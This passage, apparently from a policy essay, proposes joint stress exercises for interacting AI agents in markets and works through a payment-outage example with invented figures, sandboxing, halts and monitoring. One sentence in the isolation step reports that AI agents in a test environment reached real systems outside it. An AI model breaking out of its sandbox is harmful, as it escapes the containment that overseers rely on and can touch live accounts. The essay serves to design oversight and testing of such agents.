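| UK financial regulators, through the critical third party regime | designated suppliers to finance | rehearsals and scenario tests | partly: one supplier, with customers that choose to attend |

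UK financial regulators have a second route, because many operators of AI agents in finance are banks, insurers and asset managers they already supervise and can question about their agents under their ordinary powers. The Bank of England could therefore probably organise a voluntary exercise for agents in financial markets much as it organised the SWES, and it would know the operators better than any AI institute does. It would not have the same standing with hospital groups or glove suppliers.

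### An exercise run by the industry

AI companies and operators could also organise an exercise themselves. They have the working agents, the engineers and the computing power, and they wouldn't need to wait for legislation. They may be more open with an organiser that can't fine them. Waking Shark II is a precedent for an exercise organised by an industry body, although the financial authorities took part.

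Competition law is one obstacle. UK, EU and US law all restrict what rivals may tell one another about future prices and commercial plans, and an exercise would require much of this information. A supplier that learned how much each hospital group would pay in a shortage could use this when it next set prices. Operators could reduce the risk by giving their answers to an independent organizer that returned only totals. They would also need legal advice before agreeing on a remedy, because a joint promise to limit orders from certain suppliers might itself restrict competition, and a government official's presence would not automatically make it lawful.

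Trade secrets are a related concern. An operator could keep its agent on its own computers and connect it to the simulated market, so that nobody else saw the agent's instructions. But a rival that watched enough runs could still infer some of those instructions. For example, if a sales agent always accepted £98 and refused £97, the rival could infer that its lowest acceptable price was about £98. The organizer would therefore have to restrict access to the records of each run as well as to the agents.

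Incentives are harder to fix. Suppose a breakdown would cost each of ten operators £10 million, and one of them could prevent it by spending £15 million on slower, more cautious agents. That operator would save only £10 million, so it would have no commercial reason to spend the money, even though the group would save £100 million. The operators could share the cost, but any of them could refuse to pay. The operators might also prefer a mild scenario, or decide not to publish a bad result. And the people who would suffer from a breakdown, such as patients in hospitals without gloves, would have no say.

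A public authority can choose a scenario that participants dislike and can take those outsiders into account. It can also collect rivals' confidential plans without sharing them, and UK law limits how financial regulators can disclose what firms tell them. But an authority may lack the engineers to build a realistic test, and its powers usually end at the border, while operators and developers work across many countries.

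The two approaches can be combined. The UK financial sector already has a standing forum for this kind of work, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank of England co-chairs with UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Bailey reported in July that the group had brought together firms, authorities, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute in May 2026 to discuss the response to new AI models. In an exercise for AI agents, companies could supply the agents and help build the test environment, while the authority would choose the shock, keep the confidential answers and decide what to publish.

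## A joint exercise for interacting AI agents, step by step

An authority that persuaded operators to join an exercise would still have to decide what to test and how to measure the result, and published proposals offer parts of a design. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They think developers may need to coordinate their safety tests, and that governments could help if commercial sensitivity gets in the way. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, recommend supervised pilots in which firms, researchers and regulators would stress-test small agent economies, such as one that manages a university campus's electricity grid.

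*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by Australia's industry department, includes mandatory joint testing and a shared testing environment among the possible controls. It treats counterparties that an operator builds for its own tests as a less valid substitute. In the framework, the available controls depend on where the agents meet. An organisation that runs all the agents can test them as it likes, while on the open internet no central authority exists to order a test. A marketplace lies between these cases because its users are separate organisations that have accepted common rules, which could include a duty to take part in joint tests.

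The exercise below is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. Twelve operators use AI agents to buy and pay for supplies on one online marketplace. A public authority, the organizer, runs the agents in an isolated copy of the marketplace, where the main payment service fails for six hours.

### Step 1: choose the service to protect

The organizer first decides what has to keep working, in this case paying suppliers on time. A supplier cancels an order if the payment is late. The organizer estimates that rearranging a cancelled order costs an average of £100 in staff time and extra deliveries.

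Financial authorities have an advantage at this step because they can express most of what they care about in pounds. The Bank of England could add a pension scheme's bond sales to an insurer's. Agents in different sectors have no common unit of loss, so an organizer can't add a late payment to a leaked customer record or a hospital's shortage of gloves. The best way to handle this is to protect one service at a time and count its failures. If the organizer publishes the number of late payments as well as their cost, readers who disagree with the £100 figure can use their own.

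Even when it measures losses in pounds, the organizer should leave transfers from one party to another out of the total. If one buyer's agent outbids another's and pays £500 more than usual, the buyer loses £500 but the supplier gains it. Counting such transfers would make the organizer report a large loss when money has only changed hands.

There may also be few payment agents to test yet. In June, Breeden said consumers and merchants mainly used AI agents to recommend purchases, and people still carried out the transactions. An exercise held soon might have to use agents that operators are still preparing. Its findings would be less certain, but operators could fix problems before the agents handled real money.

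### Step 2: map participants and dependencies

Each of the twelve operators makes 100 payments an hour through the main payment service, and all of them plan to use the same backup service if the main one fails. They would need room for 1,200 extra payments an hour, but the backup has room for only 900. The map shows this shortfall before any agent has run.

Financial authorities can draw such a map largely from records they already have. For the first SWES, the Bank of England used data on derivative, repo and securities transactions to identify the most important participants, according to Banque de France and the Bank of England. AI agents have no general equivalent yet, although researchers have proposed several. Hammond and colleagues describe "ecosystem graphs", which document how datasets, models and applications depend on one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin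 and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting an agent into a market only if a central directory links its identity to a verified legal owner. The same rule would apply to agents that other agents create.

The organizer can start without a universal register. A marketplace already has records of its account holders and their payments, which are enough to identify the twelve largest operators. Those records don't show which model an agent uses or which backup service it would turn to, so the organizer has to ask the operators. They may not know the whole answer either, such as whether two payment services with different names rent the same computers.

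Operators outside the exercise are harder to account for than firms outside a financial stress test. The Bank of England scaled up firms' answers afterwards to represent whole markets. Suppose smaller operators made another 800 payments an hour through the same main service and had the same backup. Scaling up the twelve operators' losses would then give the wrong answer, because all 2,000 payments would compete for the same 900 places. The organizer would instead have to add simulated traffic for the missing operators before the run. The example in this section largely avoids the problem because the twelve operators make nearly all the payments.

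### Step 3: set the shock

The main payment service stops responding at 9 a.m. and returns at 3 p.m.

Past market crises help financial authorities decide how severe a scenario should be. Bank of England staff looked for a shock that would force most participants to act, without moving any single price further than it had previously moved in ten days. There is much less history of how AI agents behave under stress, but there are records of past failures in the services they use. In 2024, for instance, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computer systems in many organizations. An organizer can base the outage on such records and use the test to find out how the agents react.

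The organizer should try outages of several lengths, because it can't know in advance how long agents will wait before switching to the backup service. The agents in the example keep trying the main service for an hour before they switch, so they would never use the backup service in a half-hour outage, and the arrangement would look safe. The organizer should also try an outage in which the main service accepts payments but doesn't confirm them, since some agents might then pay the same invoice twice. To limit gaming, it should keep the exact scenario secret until the run.

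### Step 4: run each operator alone

In a single-operator run, the organizer connects one operator's agents to the copy of the marketplace and holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. The backup service carries only its ordinary traffic. The operator's agents wait until 10 a.m. to switch, so the first hour's 100 payments are late, at a cost of £10,000. The other 500 go through the backup service on time. Each of the twelve operators gets the same result in its own run, so their losses total £120,000.

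Many operators already test their own agents, as banks test their own balance sheets. But their results would be hard to compare if one operator assumed a quiet day and another a busy one. The organizer can remove that difference by giving every operator the same copy of the marketplace and the same day's orders.

Unlike a financial stress test, an exercise with AI agents needs to be isolated from real systems. A bank that tells the Bank of England it would sell £100 million of gilts hasn't sold anything, but an agent in a badly built test could make a real payment. In July 2026, AI agents in a test environment reached real systems outside it, so an organizer must make sure that its copy has no route to live accounts.

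*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends a sandbox, an environment in which the organizer defines, monitors and restricts every channel to the outside. Agents would get external data through approved gateways instead of browsing the web directly. Sealing the sandbox completely would be safer, but the paper warns that this makes the simulated economy less realistic. For a payment exercise, the organizer could use an imitation bank, stored web pages and simulated email accounts, all with realistic delays and mistakes.

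### Step 5: run all the agents together

In the joint run, all twelve operators' agents switch to the backup service at 10 a.m. and send it 1,200 payments an hour. Based on the map and the solo runs, the organizer would expect the service to complete 900 an hour and leave 300 late. Over five hours, that would mean 1,500 late payments, on top of the 1,200 from the first hour, and a loss of £270,000.

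The joint run is worse because the agents resend payments that the backup service has refused. These repeated requests take up a third of the service's capacity on average, so it completes only 600 payments an hour and the other 600 are late. Over five hours that makes 3,000 late payments, and the 1,200 from the first hour bring the total to 4,200. The joint loss is £420,000.

The central measure of the exercise is the joint loss divided by the sum of the losses when each operator is alone:

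joint-to-solo loss ratio = £420,000 ÷ (12 × £10,000) = 3.5

Together, the twelve operators lose three and a half times as much as you would expect from their separate tests. This ratio includes the effects of both feedback and simple crowding, which would occur even if no agent reacted to a refusal. The feedback gain is a different measure, which compares one round of damage with the round before.

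If the ratio were close to 1, single-operator tests would have predicted the total fairly accurately, and the joint run would have added little for this service and this shock. The single-operator tests could still be wrong about individual operators. For example, the ratio would be exactly 1 if six operators lost £20,000 each in the joint run and the other six lost nothing. A ratio below 1 could mean that the agents helped one another, for example because some held back payments that weren't urgent and left room for the rest.

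It could also mean that the solo tests were too pessimistic. Suppose the organizer had assumed in step 4 that other operators would fill the backup service completely. All 600 of each operator's payments would then have been late, and each operator would have lost £60,000, for a total of £720,000. The same joint loss of £420,000 would give a ratio of 0.58. The organizer has to publish what it assumed about the other operators in the solo runs, because the ratio means little without those assumptions.

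#### Why one run is not enough

The £420,000 is an average over 200 runs of the same six hours. In 160 runs, the repeated requests only slow the backup service down, and the loss is £345,000. In the other 40, the requests crash the service as soon as the agents switch to it, so all 7,200 payments are late and the loss is £720,000.

A single run would therefore give a ratio of either 2.9 or 6, never 3.5. With 200 runs, the average ratio will be within 0.2 of its true value about 19 times out of 20. The organizer should publish both outcomes along with the average, because a company that runs a payment service would prepare differently for a slowdown than for a crash.

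Two hundred joint runs, plus 200 solo runs for each of the twelve operators, amount to 4,800 six-hour sessions with one operator's agents. Paying for that many runs may be possible with twelve operators but not with thousands. Hammond and colleagues suggest that in a restricted setting, researchers might train smaller models to imitate the more expensive ones. An organizer would first have to check the imitations against the real agents, especially in how often they resend a refused request, because resending accounts for half of the extra loss in this example.

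#### Whether people could step in

Participants in the SWES scenario had days to react, enough time for their managers to discuss what to do. Market shocks can unfold much faster. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to this "flash crash" but did not cause it. AI agents may often act at a similar speed. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues expect that people will often be unable to supervise these agents in real time.

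The best reply is to include the staff's delay in the exercise. Suppose the operators' staff need until 11 a.m. to notice the problem, restart the backup service if it has crashed and stop the agents from resending payments. The backup then completes 900 payments an hour for the last four hours, and the average joint loss falls from £420,000 to £300,000. An automatic limit on resending that worked from the start would reduce it to £270,000. So in a six-hour outage, staff can prevent most of the damage that an automatic limit would. If the whole failure took 15 minutes, staff with the same delay would act too late to prevent any of the damage.

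### Step 6: feed the results back and repeat

The organizer now tells the operators that the backup service can't serve them all at once, and lets them change their agents' instructions. Many would probably tell their agents to switch sooner. The table shows what happens if all the agents switch after six minutes instead of an hour, and if the backup service limits how often they can resend a payment. Its figures are based on the assumption that without the limit, repeated requests still take up a third of the backup's capacity.

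| Change | Sum of solo losses | Joint loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £120,000 | £420,000 | 3.5 |
| Switch after six minutes | £12,000 | £366,000 | 30.5 |
| Limit on resending | £120,000 | £270,000 | 2.25 |
| Both | £12,000 | £189,000 | 15.75 |

Switching sooner cuts the solo losses by 90 per cent, so an operator that tested alone would think it had almost solved the problem. The joint loss falls by only 13 per cent, because most of the payments that used to wait for the main service now compete for places at the backup. The ratio rises to 30.5 even though the operators are better off. A high ratio shows that solo tests are a poor guide, but it doesn't measure how bad the outcome is. If agents switched instantly, the solo losses would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. The organizer should always publish the solo and joint losses with the ratio.

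The exercise can be repeated only if its participants stay much the same. Banks and pension schemes stay similar for long enough to complete two rounds, even if some of their positions change. The membership of an agent marketplace may change within weeks, because operators join and leave and some agents may create others.

An organizer can partly avoid this by copying every operator's agents on the same day and using those copies throughout. If the runs take days instead of months, many of the results will arrive before the agents have changed much. When one operator later updates its agent, the organizer can test the new version with the copies from the other eleven operators. This is harder if many operators update at once, for instance because they share a developer. Hammond and colleagues raise the possibility that, for the most important systems, regulators might have to control the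 timing of model updates or limit their size and frequency.

The organizer can also use stored copies to measure how much each operator costs the others. Removing one of the twelve would leave 1,100 payments an hour competing for the backup service. If the service still completed 600 of them, the joint loss would fall by £60,000, from £420,000 to £360,000. The removed operator's own share of the loss was £35,000, so its presence had cost the other eleven £25,000.

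*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes charging agents for harm of this kind. An operator facing a £25,000 charge would have a reason to hold back payments that could wait. But the charge would depend on a simulation that the operator could dispute, and it would be hard to set in advance. Tomašev and colleagues themselves caution that it is not always possible to estimate costs and risks reliably before a complex task.

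### Step 7: publish

The organizer publishes the shock, the solo and joint losses, the spread of results across runs, and the dates it copied the agents. It gives each operator its own detailed results privately.

Financial authorities publish only combined results, but totals for twelve operators would hide individual results less well than totals for some 50 firms, particularly if nine of the twelve use the same developer's model. The organizer can reduce this problem by reporting on the service instead of the agents. For example, it could report that the backup service needs capacity for 1,200 payments an hour and a limit on repeated requests, without identifying whose agents sent the most.

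Some findings could help an attacker. Anyone who read that repeated requests crashed the backup service in a fifth of the runs would know how to try to crash it. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends sharing information about vulnerabilities and incidents through hubs that only vetted people and designated monitoring systems can use. In the example, the organizer would warn the backup service's operator immediately and publish the details after the operator had fixed the fault.

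Publication also makes it possible to compare the exercise with real events. Banque de France and the Bank of England consider a later review of models and assumptions essential. After the next real outage, the organizer could compare the number of late payments with the number in the exercise. If agents re-sent far fewer payments than their copies had, the organizer would know that the simulation had exaggerated the danger. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. Because payment services probably fail more often than government bond markets do, an agent exercise might build up evidence of its accuracy faster than financial stress tests have.

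### What cheaper tools would catch

The full exercise requires a working copy of the marketplace, twelve willing operators and thousands of runs. Much less effort would be enough to reveal or prevent some of the £420,000 loss.

Single-operator tests would show that each agent wastes an hour before switching. The dependency map, made in the second step of the exercise, would show that 1,200 payments an hour can't fit into 900 places. From these two results, the organizer could predict £270,000 of the loss without a joint run, but would miss the other £150,000, which is caused by repeated requests.

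Incident reports come from real events, so they don't depend on a simulation being realistic. They can also reveal failures no organizer would have thought to test. But somebody has to suffer the first failure, and each operator's report may contain only its own part of it. Twelve reports of a slow backup service would point to the cause only once someone combined them. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to provide too little infrastructure for incident reporting, because it earns them less than tools that make agents more useful. The researchers think this may justify some government support.

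Unlike the other tools, a rate limit can prevent harm that nobody has predicted. If the backup service accepted only one repeated request per payment every half hour, it could probably avoid most of the slowdown and the crashes without any information about the agents. But limits have little effect on agents that do the wrong thing at an ordinary speed. If all twelve operators' agents relied on the same faulty price list and paid the wrong amounts, they might never exceed a limit.

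Automatic halts go further and stop activity once it crosses a threshold. US exchanges temporarily halted trading during the 2010 flash crash, and Tomašev and colleagues propose a graduated version for AI agents. It would begin with higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents and could end with a pause of all nonessential activity. Monitoring systems would trigger it when, for instance, transactions between agents suddenly became much more frequent. The halt would have to cover every task an agent had delegated to other agents, or some of the work would continue after the agent stopped.

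The threshold for the halt is difficult to choose. The twelve operators normally send the backup service almost nothing, so the sudden arrival of 1,200 payments an hour would look like an attack. If that triggered the halt, the backup service would close just when the operators needed it. If it stayed closed until the main service returned, all 7,200 payments would be late and the loss would rise to £720,000. A joint exercise could help by showing how a legitimate switch to the backup differs from a flood of repeated requests.

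| Failure | Single-operator test | Incident reports | Rate limit or halt | Joint exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents wait too long before switching | finds it | find it after an outage | no effect | finds it |
| Agents fill the backup service with ordinary payments | misses it | find it if someone combines them | can't create more room | finds it |
| Repeated requests crash the backup service | misses it | find it after a crash | can prevent it | finds it, given enough runs |
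| All agents pay wrong amounts from one faulty price list | finds it if the test includes the list | find it after the payments | usually misses it | finds it if the scenario includes the list |
| A kind of failure nobody has imagined | misses it | find it after it happens | may contain it | may find it by chance |

An authority with a small budget should probably start with the map and the limit on repeated requests. In the example, the limit would reduce the joint loss to £270,000. If the backup service could then handle another 300 payments an hour, the loss would fall to £120,000 and the ratio to 1, without any joint run. But this works only because engineers have long known that repeated requests can overload a service. Agents that negotiate prices, change suppliers or pass work to one another could react in ways for which nobody has yet designed a limit, so a joint run would be much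 more useful for them.
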